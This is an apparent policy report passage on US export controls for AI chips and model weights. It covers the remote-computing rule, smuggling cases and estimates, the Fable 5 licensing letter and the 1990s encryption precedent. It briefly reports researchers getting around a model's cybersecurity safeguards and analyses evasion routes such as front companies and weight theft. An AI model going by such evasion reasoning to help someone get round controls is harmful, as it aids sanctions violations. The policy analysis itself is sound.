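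Nvidia's specifications for the H200 list about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. This is consistent with the January rule in the Federal Register, which treats the H200 as a chip with a TPP below 21,000. To get the total for a group of chips, the firm adds up their individual TPPs, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. The table applies the same method to three generations of Nvidia chips.

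| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

Ninety-five H200 servers use about a megawatt of electricity and would cost about $30 million, assuming roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server. That is a lot for a company of 30 people, but such a company could run them because a data center of this size needs few staff. The threshold will also apply to fewer servers as chips improve, since 42 B200 servers already exceed it.

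Suppose a 30-person American cloud company has 120 H200 servers in Malaysia, with 960 chips in total. It rents 400 chips to a Chinese games company, which is 6.3 million TPP and below the threshold. It then rents another 400 to a Singapore firm that turns out to have a Chinese parent, bringing the total to 12.7 million TPP. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing for "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, which suggests that the two customers count together. But another law firm, Wiley, describes it as computing for "an entity" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), which could mean that each customer has its own limit. A manager who reads only one of these alerts could misjudge whether the rentals count together.

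Splitting the chips between buildings might not help, because the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work across a network. Since TPP measures a chip's speed and not how long it is rented, renting 800 H200s for a weekend seems to count the same as renting them for a year. The company can ask BIS about these points or comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, but it must decide now whether to renew its customers' contracts.

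A company with 50 H200 servers is below the threshold even if it rents all of them to Chinese customers. It may still need a license to import more servers into Malaysia, unless it qualifies for the exemption for American companies. The knowledge requirement is also more lenient toward honest mistakes than the country requirement. If the cloud company did not know, and had no strong reason to suspect, that its Singapore customer was Chinese-owned, it has probably not violated the data center rule. By contrast, a firm that ships servers to Thailand without a required license is civilly liable regardless of what it knew.

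### When renting was legal

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It reasoned that renting out computing power was not an export because the customer receives only the results of a calculation, not hardware, software or controlled technology. As Wiley points out, a data center could therefore let a customer use its chips remotely from a country to which shipping them required a license.

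Chinese companies made use of this. In June 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so that their employer could train an AI model on about 300 rented servers there. If each server held eight H100s, their combined performance was about 38 million TPP, more than three times the current threshold.

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026, BIS was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after a capable Chinese model, Kimi K3, drew attention to the practice. In November, the government restricted such rentals. Although the rule doesn't quite declare renting to be an export, it makes anyone who exports or transfers the chips responsible for what the data center will do.

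The rule may also affect past deployments. Morrison Foerster warns that it contains "significant but contestable" assertions about whether earlier deployments that served Chinese companies were legal. A small cloud company that relied on the 2009 opinion, and then on the May 2026 guidance that it could keep using its chips, might now have to ask a lawyer whether to disclose conduct that it had good reason to think lawful. This gives firms less incentive to read guidance carefully, because a competitor that never looked up BIS's opinions is in the same position and spent less on compliance.

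### The criminal cases

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to unlawfully export $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. The servers were made by Super Micro, a big American manufacturer. One of the defendants, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder, executive vice president and board member of the company. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. BIS, which helped lead the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

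The second case involves Greg Lui and the technology company he owns in California's San Gabriel Valley. Agents arrested him on October 1, 2026, on a three-count indictment. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), Lui allegedly used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send China more than $300 million of servers. At $40,000 a chip, that would be about 7,500 chips, ten times the number of H200s needed to cross the new threshold.

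Other cases more clearly involve small resellers. The table gives each case's status when the authorities announced it. Everything in the table is an allegation except the guilty plea.

| Case | Goods involved | Status | Part played by the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion | Three people charged, March 2026 | Large manufacturer; the alleged plot included a senior insider |
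| Lui, California | Over $300 million | Owner arrested, October 2026 | Owner's technology company |
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million | Firm and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025 | Small company that bought and exported chips |
| ALX Solutions, California | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged, August 2025 | Company founded soon after the 2022 chip controls |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Several hundred chips | Four people charged, November 2025 | Alleged front that sold no real estate |
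| Singapore servers | $390 million | Three men charged with fraud, February 2025 | Suppliers allegedly deceived about the end user |

If the allegations are true, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor look like companies that existed mainly to evade the controls. The usual tools are of little use against such a firm. Compliance seminars don't help, because its business already depends on knowing which chips are restricted. A denial order has little effect because the firm has no lawful exports to lose. A large fine does little because the company has few assets and its owners can start another one.

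The suppliers in the Singapore case are at the opposite end. Prosecutors there treat them as victims of fraud, because the buyers allegedly lied about who would use the servers. The suppliers may have asked the right questions and received false answers, or they may have asked very little, as Paes suspected of the jet engine maker with the surprise order for 100. Criminal charges against a buyer do not show how careful the seller was, and a prosecutor trying to prove fraud has no reason to dwell on the seller's carelessness.

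Suppose a 30-person server distributor in Texas receives an order for 100 AI servers, containing 800 chips in total, from a Malaysian company that is three months old. The order is worth more than the distributor usually earns in a year. The buyer signs a form promising not to resell the servers, and the distributor files the form and ships the order. As in the gravity meter example, this is compliance on paper, but with far more money involved. If the servers end up in China, BIS could argue that a new company with no obvious use for that many chips was a red flag.

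No published case exactly fits this distributor. Nearly all the AI server prosecutions allege deliberate evasion, as one would expect, since prosecutors in criminal cases have to prove willfulness. These cases therefore don't show whether careless distributors supply a small or a large share of the chips that evaders obtain. But evaders have to buy their servers from somebody, and the Super Micro case shows that the weak point can be inside a large manufacturer with a full compliance department.

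### How many chips have reached China

Estimates of smuggling differ widely because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) relied largely on public reports of smuggling to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to conclude that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had entered China in three months.

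The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses the firm's own data to put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by electric power. If a data center needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips.

| Estimate | Evidence | Approximate number of chips |
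|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Public reports | 140,000 in 2024; range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| *Financial Times* | Contracts, filings and interviews | 25,000 or more in three months of 2025 |
| Nanos and colleagues | SemiAnalysis's own data | 750,000–1.1 million in total |
| Three largest US criminal cases | Value of goods in the charges and plea | 74,000 |

These estimates are more compatible than they look. If most of SemiAnalysis's total arrived over three years, that would be 250,000 to 370,000 chips a year, within Grunewald and Fist's range for 2024 but well above their median. At $40,000 a chip, the *Financial Times* figure amounts to about 100,000 chips a year, and the newspaper presented it as a minimum. Each method has its own bias. Estimates based on press reports leave out smuggling that no journalist hears about, but they can also include the same shipment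 twice when several outlets cover it. SemiAnalysis sells its data, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

If prosecutors can prove them, the criminal cases set a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. They also give a very rough idea of how much smuggling the authorities detect. The 74,000 chips in those cases would be 7–10% of the SemiAnalysis total. One case accounts for most of those chips, so the chance that any single small reseller gets caught could be much lower.

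Even if smuggling supplies Chinese AI developers with only 100,000 chips a year, a low estimate, that is over 130 times the number that triggers the November rule. A small cloud company that turns away a Chinese customer wanting 800 chips may reasonably wonder whether the customer will get them another way.

### How law-abiding firms reacted

Within days of the November rule, some chip sellers set a stricter limit than it requires. They said they would not supply "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, if any of the neoclouds' capacity went to Chinese firms, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The government's limit is 12 million TPP, or 758 H200s.

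The sellers have sensible reasons for this. A seller is liable for what it knows about the data center, and it cannot monitor how many chips a neocloud assigns to each customer from week to week. A complete ban is easier to check and to write into a contract. The seller gives up a few customers, but our 30-person cloud company might have to choose between dropping its games customer, which it can legally serve at 400 chips, and losing its supply of new hardware. Its decision would then have little to do with BIS's penalties.

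Something similar happened in the space industry, where foreign contractors asked for bids without American equipment because they did not want to deal with the ITAR. In both cases, small firms lost permitted sales because a business partner feared the rules and stayed away, which is also a form of exit.

The financial effects also appeared quickly. By early December, SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule came out, according to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI (2026). Nvidia had reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had put related loans on hold. Some of this business will probably resume once companies obtain licenses, so the figure reflects confusion in the first two weeks more than permanent losses. Delays could still hurt small firms most, because a start-up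 that borrowed to buy servers has to make its loan payments whether or not the servers arrive, while a large cloud provider can wait three months for a shipment.

Chinese AI companies are also adapting, and SemiAnalysis expects them to train more of their models in China and use overseas data centers mainly to run finished models. They had moved work abroad because the old rules let them rent chips there that they could not import. The new rule removes much of that advantage. How much of that work they move back to China will depend on how many chips they can get there through licenses, domestic manufacturers or smuggling.

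Nvidia had earlier responded by redesigning its products. The October 2022 controls applied to chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route by basing the controls on total processing performance (TPP) and on TPP per unit of chip area. Nvidia then offered the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under a threshold of 2,400. In April 2025, BIS restricted the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mainly for inventory it could no longer sell.

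Redesigning a chip to stay under a published limit is legal, and it shows that Nvidia was reading the rules closely. It is not an option for most small firms. Nvidia could write off $4.5 billion and continue to grow, while a chip start-up that designed its only product around a threshold could go bankrupt if BIS moved it. A neocloud can do something similar at lower cost by limiting how many chips it rents to Chinese customers, but its supplier may not allow it.

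### High prices and few inspectors

The sensor company saved $100,000 a year in compliance costs by violating the rules. A smuggler of AI chips can earn far more than that from one sale. The *Financial Times* found that servers with eight B200 chips were selling in China for about 50% more than in the United States.

Suppose a small reseller buys $5 million of servers and sells them to a Chinese customer for $7.5 million, paid in advance. It makes $2.5 million and has $1 million in other assets. If the authorities catch it, it loses both. An owner who cared only about money, and not about prison, would smuggle the servers whenever the chance of being caught was below 71% (2.5 ÷ 3.5). The sensor company's threshold was only 10%. Raising the maximum fine would make no difference to either firm.

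Prison could change the decision, but only if the owner thinks it is fairly likely. The table shows how much the owner would have to value avoiding prison, assuming that everyone caught goes to prison.

| Chance of being caught | Value the owner must place on avoiding prison |
|---|---|
| 2% | $121.5 million |
| 10% | $21.5 million |
| 30% | $4.8 million |
| 50% | $1.5 million |

These figures understate how much a long sentence deters the many people who would pay almost anything to stay out of prison, but those people probably don't become chip smugglers. Someone willing to take the risk may also have left the country by the time investigators arrive, in which case the threat of prison adds little deterrence.

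Detection therefore matters much more than the size of the penalty, but few officials look for violations. BIS's 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025 covered all the goods it controls and averaged only 25 per country visited. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. Grunewald and Fist noted in 2025 that one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region most of the alleged smuggling routes in these cases passed through. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026 but gives no numbers.

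A check also shows only where a server is on the day of the visit. If the chips are rented out, an inspector who counts 120 servers in Malaysia cannot see who is using them. To enforce the 12 million TPP limit, BIS will need contracts, customer records and perhaps usage logs, which the cloud company holds. The rule therefore depends on self-reporting, like the deemed-export rule, though a cloud company's invoices leave some record of its customers.

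High prices have the opposite effect on lawful firms. Because advanced chips are scarce and valuable, a neocloud cannot risk being cut off by its supplier, and the supplier cannot risk losing its access to Nvidia. This gives the few companies at the top of the supply chain a power over small firms that BIS lacks, and they can use it without proving a violation. This threat should work well on companies that want to stay in business but badly on front companies, which lie to their suppliers and need the chips only once.

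The November rule could also make smuggling more profitable. A Chinese developer that could legally rent 2,400 chips in Malaysia had less reason to pay a 50% premium for smuggled ones. If it can no longer rent them, demand for smuggled chips may rise, and so may their price. Licensed H200 sales to China, by contrast, would reduce the premium on that chip, and smugglers would then concentrate on newer ones. As long as demand stays about the same, the price of a B200 server in Shenzhen should rise if smuggling becomes harder and fall if chips are getting through easily. Over the next year, that price may therefore be a better guide to whether enforcement is working than the number of indictments.

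## Model weights and the encryption precedent

A finished AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights. Its developer may have spent more than $100 million on computing to produce it, but anyone with access to the file can copy it in a few hours. This makes model weights more like our sensor company's production drawings than like chips. The United States has written only one export control specifically for weights and never enforced it. The closest precedent is probably the export licensing of encryption software in the 1990s, since that software was also valuable and easy to copy.

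### The control that BIS never enforced

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of advanced "closed-weight" models, meaning those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations whose developers keep the weights private. Exporting these weights anywhere would have required a license or a license exception. BIS explained that the weights are the part worth protecting because a model's basic design is often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer. It also warned that thieves could copy weights and send them anywhere instantly.

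An exception allowed companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories to receive controlled weights in any of those places without a license. They could also store the weights in most other countries, but not in China or embargoed states, if the facility met security standards that BIS planned to apply from January 2026.

Published weights needed no license. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this left most open AI development outside the controls. A company could avoid the license requirement by publishing its model, which would also make it available to the governments BIS was worried about. The exemption made little difference at first, because Meta's largest published model had used about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, less than half the threshold.

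The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also covered models made abroad. Weights above the threshold were subject to the EAR if a foreign data center had produced them on controlled chips. This included versions changed by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) or quantization (storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory). A London company that fine-tuned a controlled model on Nvidia servers would therefore have had to follow American rules for the result.

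Cloud companies faced a new red flag when a customer based outside the United States and the 18 allies wanted computing power to train a model covered by 4E091. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer would export the weights. If so, the company had to apply for any necessary license or tell the customer to get one. A company that helped train the model without asking risked liability for aiding a violation.

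The rules for foreign employees were harder to work out. BIS put weights in the technology group of its control list, so giving them to a foreign employee would ordinarily be a deemed export. But BIS exempts deemed exports from its main license requirements for advanced-chip technology, so a firm had to check whether a similar exemption covered weights before giving a foreign engineer a copy.

The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A company in Indonesia, for example, could have used the most advanced American model without possessing its weights.

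BIS dropped enforcement of 4E091 in May 2025, two days before firms had to start complying, but the entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. A manager who looked it up in that time would have found a worldwide license requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented computing, rescinded it. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a few parts of the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide reach over foreign-made chips, but deleted 4E091. BIS did not replace it with another control on weights.

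### A letter instead of a rule

Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had restricted two AI models without using 4E091. On June 12, 2026, it sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export its Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around the safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity uses of Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

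Anthropic turned off both models for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Commerce lifted the restriction 18 days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the restriction if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

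The legal basis for Commerce's letter is unsettled. It was an "is informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a license for particular exports. One question, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, is whether a developer exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the weights of a hosted model usually stay in the United States, and users abroad only access the model remotely. BIS's 2009 opinion that rented computing is not an export seems to cover a chatbot's reply too.

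Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the letter "standardless". This is a particular problem for small firms, which cannot look up a private letter to another company or use it to classify their own products. Commerce chose not to enforce its published control on weights, and it restricted access to two models by a method nobody could have prepared for.

The letter bound only Anthropic, but it also affected Anthropic's customers. If our sensor company used a coding assistant that sends requests to Fable 5, the assistant would have stopped working on June 12, even if every engineer was American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find every tool that calls a restricted model and determine whether foreign staff or contractors can reach the model, even indirectly. The operations manager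 probably has no list of these tools, since a software vendor can change the model behind a product without telling its customers.

Other policies of 2026 have also avoided a general license requirement for weights. Sobhan reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the think tank R Street, goes further and argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints.

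### Which firms a weights rule would reach

Very few small firms could train a model above the 4E091 threshold. Suppose an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its maximum at 16-bit precision. The time needed is then:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At $2.50 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $170 million. A developer could do it in a little over three months with 30,000 chips. The 30-person cloud company from the previous section, with 960 chips, would need more than eight years.

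This may not stay true for long. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the same training run would cost about $43 million in four years. A fixed threshold would gradually apply to smaller companies, though BIS designed the 4E091 threshold to be adjustable.

A small firm could also come under the rule by handling a model that someone else trained. For example, a large developer might give a copy of its weights to a 20-person security company to test how well the developer protects them. The company would then hold an asset that cost $170 million to make, and it would have to know where every copy is and who can open it. If an engineer made a quantized copy and took it on a laptop to a conference in Singapore, that would be an export, though the engineer may think of it as bringing work along.

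4E091 would mostly not have applied to small hosting companies, because they usually run published models. A company hosting a customer's private model would have had to ask how many operations went into training it, since the file's name doesn't include that, and then decide whether to believe the answer. A customer who fine-tuned someone else's model may not know the number.

### How firms responded to the encryption rules

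In the early 1990s, the State Department required a license to export most encryption software under the ITAR, the rules for arms exports. Encryption's strength depends partly on the length of the key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities.

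Many large companies complied by weakening the encryption in their exports. Netscape sold a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and gave foreign customers a 40-bit version. In August 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message from the export version in eight days, using spare computing time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Foreign customers could see that they were getting an inferior product, and Americans often got one too. A National Research Council committee concluded in 1996 that the controls had reduced the supply of strong encryption in the United States, partly because companies did not want to maintain two versions.

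The government moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996. It also let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain the keys. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

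Other companies moved the work abroad. C2Net, a small California company that sold secure web server software, had its encryption written outside the United States so it could sell the full-strength product everywhere. Sun Microsystems announced in 1997 that it would sell encryption software from a Russian company, Elvis+. RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired two local programmers whose free encryption software was already widely used. American staff could not freely direct these projects, because the rules also restricted technical help to foreign encryption developers. The companies therefore had to rely on foreign programmers, which moved skills abroad as well as sales.

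Publication was another way around the rules. In 1991, Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued the case for about three years and dropped it in 1996 without charges. The controls covered source code on a disk but not in a printed book, so Zimmermann's company later printed the code of a new version in books totaling more than 6,000 pages, and volunteers in Europe scanned them to rebuild the program.

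Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, went to court instead. He wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, and the State Department said he needed a license. A federal district court held in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In 1999, an appeals court panel agreed and held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning it required official permission before publication. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before it could. Another appeals court held in 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code. No appeals court left a binding ruling that the encryption licensing system was unconstitutional.

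Meanwhile, foreign competition was growing. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University and Network Associates found 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, up from 656 in a December 1997 count. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. These surveys showed that foreign buyers had alternatives, but not that export controls had created them, since European companies would have sold encryption anyway. Network Associates also sold encryption products, so it had an interest in looser rules.

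In January 2000, the government let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most destinations after a one-time review, though they usually had to report the exports afterward. Anyone could publish encryption source code online if they notified the government of its location. BIS still enforced the remaining controls. In 2014, it fined Wind River Systems, a subsidiary of Intel, $750,000 for unlicensed sales of encryption software to foreign governments and listed parties, although the company had disclosed the sales.

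The controls probably delayed the arrival of strong encryption in the browsers and email programs that most people used, though they did not stop a determined foreign user from getting it. If the aim was to keep ordinary foreign communications easy to read for a few more years, the controls may have partly worked. The delay also meant lost sales and weaker security for American companies and their customers.

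### How weights compare with encryption

The comparison depends heavily on whether the developer publishes the weights.

| | Encryption in the 1990s | Closed weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | From a few lines of code to thousands of pages | Often hundreds of gigabytes or more | The same, though many models are smaller |
| Secrecy | The best methods were public | Secret | Public |
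| Holders | Thousands of companies and hobbyists | Developers and the few firms they trust with copies | Anyone who downloads them |
| Motive to guard the asset | Weak, since sellers wanted everyone to use it | Strong, since rivals could use a stolen copy | None after publication |
| What a user needs | An ordinary computer | Expensive servers | From a laptop to expensive servers |
| Foreign availability | Hundreds of products | Foreign rivals, but not the same model | Capable Chinese models |

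Model weights are easy to move even when the model is large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can send it in a little over two hours. But nobody could export the weights as a printed book, as was done with PGP's source code, because printing them in ordinary type would take about 670 million pages. If someone is monitoring a company's network, a terabyte leaving it is also easier to notice than a page of source code in an email.

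The biggest differences between encryption software and closed model weights are that the weights are secret and the developer has a commercial reason to keep them secret. An encryption company made money by putting its program on as many foreign computers as possible, so each export control reduced its sales. A closed-weight developer sells access to the model's outputs without releasing the weights, and it would want to stop rivals from copying them even if export controls did not exist. Its interest is therefore close to the government's, but the government might want protection against a foreign intelligence service, while the company might consider protection against ordinary thieves good enough.

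A single theft of a model's weights may be enough to defeat a control, since the thief can make any number of copies, and the chance of a theft rises with the number of firms that hold the file. Suppose that each firm has a 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 5%, with five holders, and about 63% with 100. The 1% rate is invented, but the example shows why a control that might work for a handful of developers could fail once small hosting and testing firms have copies too.

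Published weights are much closer to encryption. Their developers want wide use, foreign alternatives exist, and the government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. An essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that when open-weight releases and fine-tuning communities spread AI development around the world, export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed. Encryption's history supports that view, except that running a very large model takes a server with several hundred thousand dollars' worth of chips, so the chip controls still limit who can use the weights at scale. R Street's argument about physical chokepoints is therefore a stronger case for controlling hardware than against controlling models at all.

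The speech argument may be weaker for weights. Bernstein's code was written for people to read as well as for computers to run, and the 1999 opinion was expressly limited to source code. Nobody can learn how a model works by reading a trillion numbers. But researchers study published weights and share them to test each other's results, so a court could still find that a ban on publication restricts speech.

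A control on weights also doesn't cover the model's answers. According to another essay in Just Security, advanced models can probably generate technical information that the ITAR or EAR controls. Encryption programs don't have this problem. A foreign company could also train its own model on a large number of answers and gain some of the benefit of the original weights without obtaining them.

The analogy is strongest for a restriction like the June letter, which stopped a developer from selling its product to foreign customers and, in practice, to Americans. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. Foreign satellite buyers had reacted to the ITAR in much the same way.

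### Forecasts for compliance, evasion and exit

The probabilities in the following forecasts are rough judgments. The first five forecasts assume that the United States brings back a control like 4E091, with a similar threshold and an exemption for published weights, and enforces it for three years. The last assumes repeated restrictions on access by foreign nationals.

| Forecast | Probability | What would count against it |
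|---|---|---|
| Large closed-weight developers mostly comply in practice | 90% | Audits find unlicensed copies in several countries |
| Most violations at small firms are unknowing | 80% | Messages show that staff usually knew about the rule |
| Most small firms that need a model to modify choose a published one over a licensed closed one | 85% | Many small firms apply for licenses |
| Most deliberate evasion involves theft by insiders or hackers | 80% | Developers or hosts are caught selling copies |
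| Fewer than one in 20 small US AI firms move development abroad because of the rule | 75% | Business registrations and surveys show more moving |
| Small customers mostly comply on paper with nationality checks | 70% | Providers find that customers' lists of users are accurate |

Large developers will probably comply because the rule would mostly require what they already want to do. Compliance will be harder for small firms that have a legitimate copy of the weights. If a remote contractor logs in from abroad, or a cloud service stores a backup in another country, the firm could unintentionally export the weights without a license. It would probably never find out, since the original file would still be in place.

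Most small firms would avoid the problem by using published models. This counts as exit if they would otherwise have used a closed model, but they would lose much less than small satellite suppliers did by giving up foreign customers. Some would choose Chinese models. Moving abroad is less likely than it was for encryption companies, because the foreign-made weights rule would apply to a firm wherever it used controlled chips. Developers are unlikely to publish a model that cost $170 million just to avoid applying for a license. A small firm that has spent $20,000 fine-tuning a published model might be more willing to publish the result for that reason.

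Few small firms will have controlled weights to sell, so deliberate evasion probably won't look much like chip smuggling. But an employee at a firm that has them might sell a copy. Suppose a buyer offers a tester $2 million, and the tester has a 10% chance of being caught, which would mean losing the money and going to prison. A tester who cared only about the expected payoff would refuse only if avoiding prison were worth more than $18 million to them. A fine on the employer would not change that calculation, though it might persuade the employer to watch its staff more closely.

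Restrictions on access would affect far more small firms than restrictions on weights. After another shutdown or two, developers would probably ask business customers to certify which users are foreign nationals, much as employers answer a question about export licenses on the visa form. The manager of a 30-person company would tick a box and might forget that a contractor in Poland also uses the coding assistant.

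## Design choices that could change how small firms respond

Whether a small firm complies, files a form or gives up a sale often depends on details that officials can change, such as where a threshold is set or who has to check the customer. BIS has tried several such changes for AI chips, and Congress is considering more.

Three bills would change the chip rules again. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, such as the B200, to China for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act covers tracking chips after export, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described the move to include all three in the annual defense bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales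 to China*, House and Senate leaders later agreed to include them, and Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on December 3. Congress still has to pass the package, whose final text was due within days.

### Numbers or knowledge

A rule can require a license when a chip's total processing performance (TPP) or another technical measure exceeds a set threshold, or when the seller knows something about the buyer's plans. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS when it introduced its first broad chip controls on China in 2022, preferred clear technical thresholds. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, he thought they were more durable and effective than relying only on named companies and case-by-case reviews.

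Numerical thresholds should mainly reduce unknowing violations. The manager of our sensor company can compare the gravity meter's accuracy with a figure on the control list, but will find it much harder to judge whether the company has "reason to know" what a distributor will do with the meter.

A knowledge standard covers suspicious sales that numerical thresholds would miss. NYU's *When Loopholes Create Liability Pitfalls* warns that companies relying on an apparent gap in the technical limits can still be liable under the catch-all controls on military uses. Carlson and Huneke (2025), in *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion*, add that BIS is interpreting "knowledge" more broadly. In response, a small exporter may question its customers more carefully or refuse every order from China.

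Thresholds encourage firms to design products that stay just below them, as Nvidia did with the H20 chip and American software companies did with 40-bit encryption. But BIS can spot a chip just under the limit more easily than it can find out how thousands of managers interpret "reason to know", and it can respond by moving the limit, as it did twice with Nvidia.

BIS could set numerical thresholds for ordinary sales and keep the knowledge standard for firms that ignore red flags, as long as it also lists which checks are sufficient. Shavell's result on negligence suggests that small firms would then take more care, because doing so would protect them from fines. The November 2026 rule on rented computing combines a numerical threshold with a knowledge standard. It is already in force, but BIS is still taking comments and could add a list of sufficient checks.

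### Exceptions for small quantities

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere, but it had an exception for small orders. An exporter could send one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, unless the recipient was in China or another embargoed country or had its headquarters there. The table converts this limit into a number of chips and compares it with the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP.

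| Chip | Most chips under the Diffusion Rule exception, per year | Most chips under the November threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,388 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,699 | 757 |
| B200 | 747 | 333 |

At $40,000 a chip, 1,699 H200s would cost about $68 million, so the exception would have covered almost any purchase a small firm could afford. It should have reduced exit by sparing firms the expense of waiting for a license. A start-up that could rent out an eight-chip server at $2.50 per chip-hour would lose about $30,000 in rent during a 62-day wait, or 9% of the server's price.

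An evader could abuse such an exception by splitting a large order among front companies. Ten fronts could have bought almost 17,000 H200s a year between them. If BIS lowered the limit to 100 chips and counted all purchases by the same owners together, the evader would need 170 fronts with no visible connection to buy as many. A small firm could still buy 12 servers, worth nearly $4 million.

Nobody knows how exporters would have used the exception, because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and has since removed most of it. The best evidence is that the encryption industry made heavy use of the quick approvals for 40-bit products, which shows that firms will change what they sell to qualify for an easier procedure.

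### Who has to check the customer

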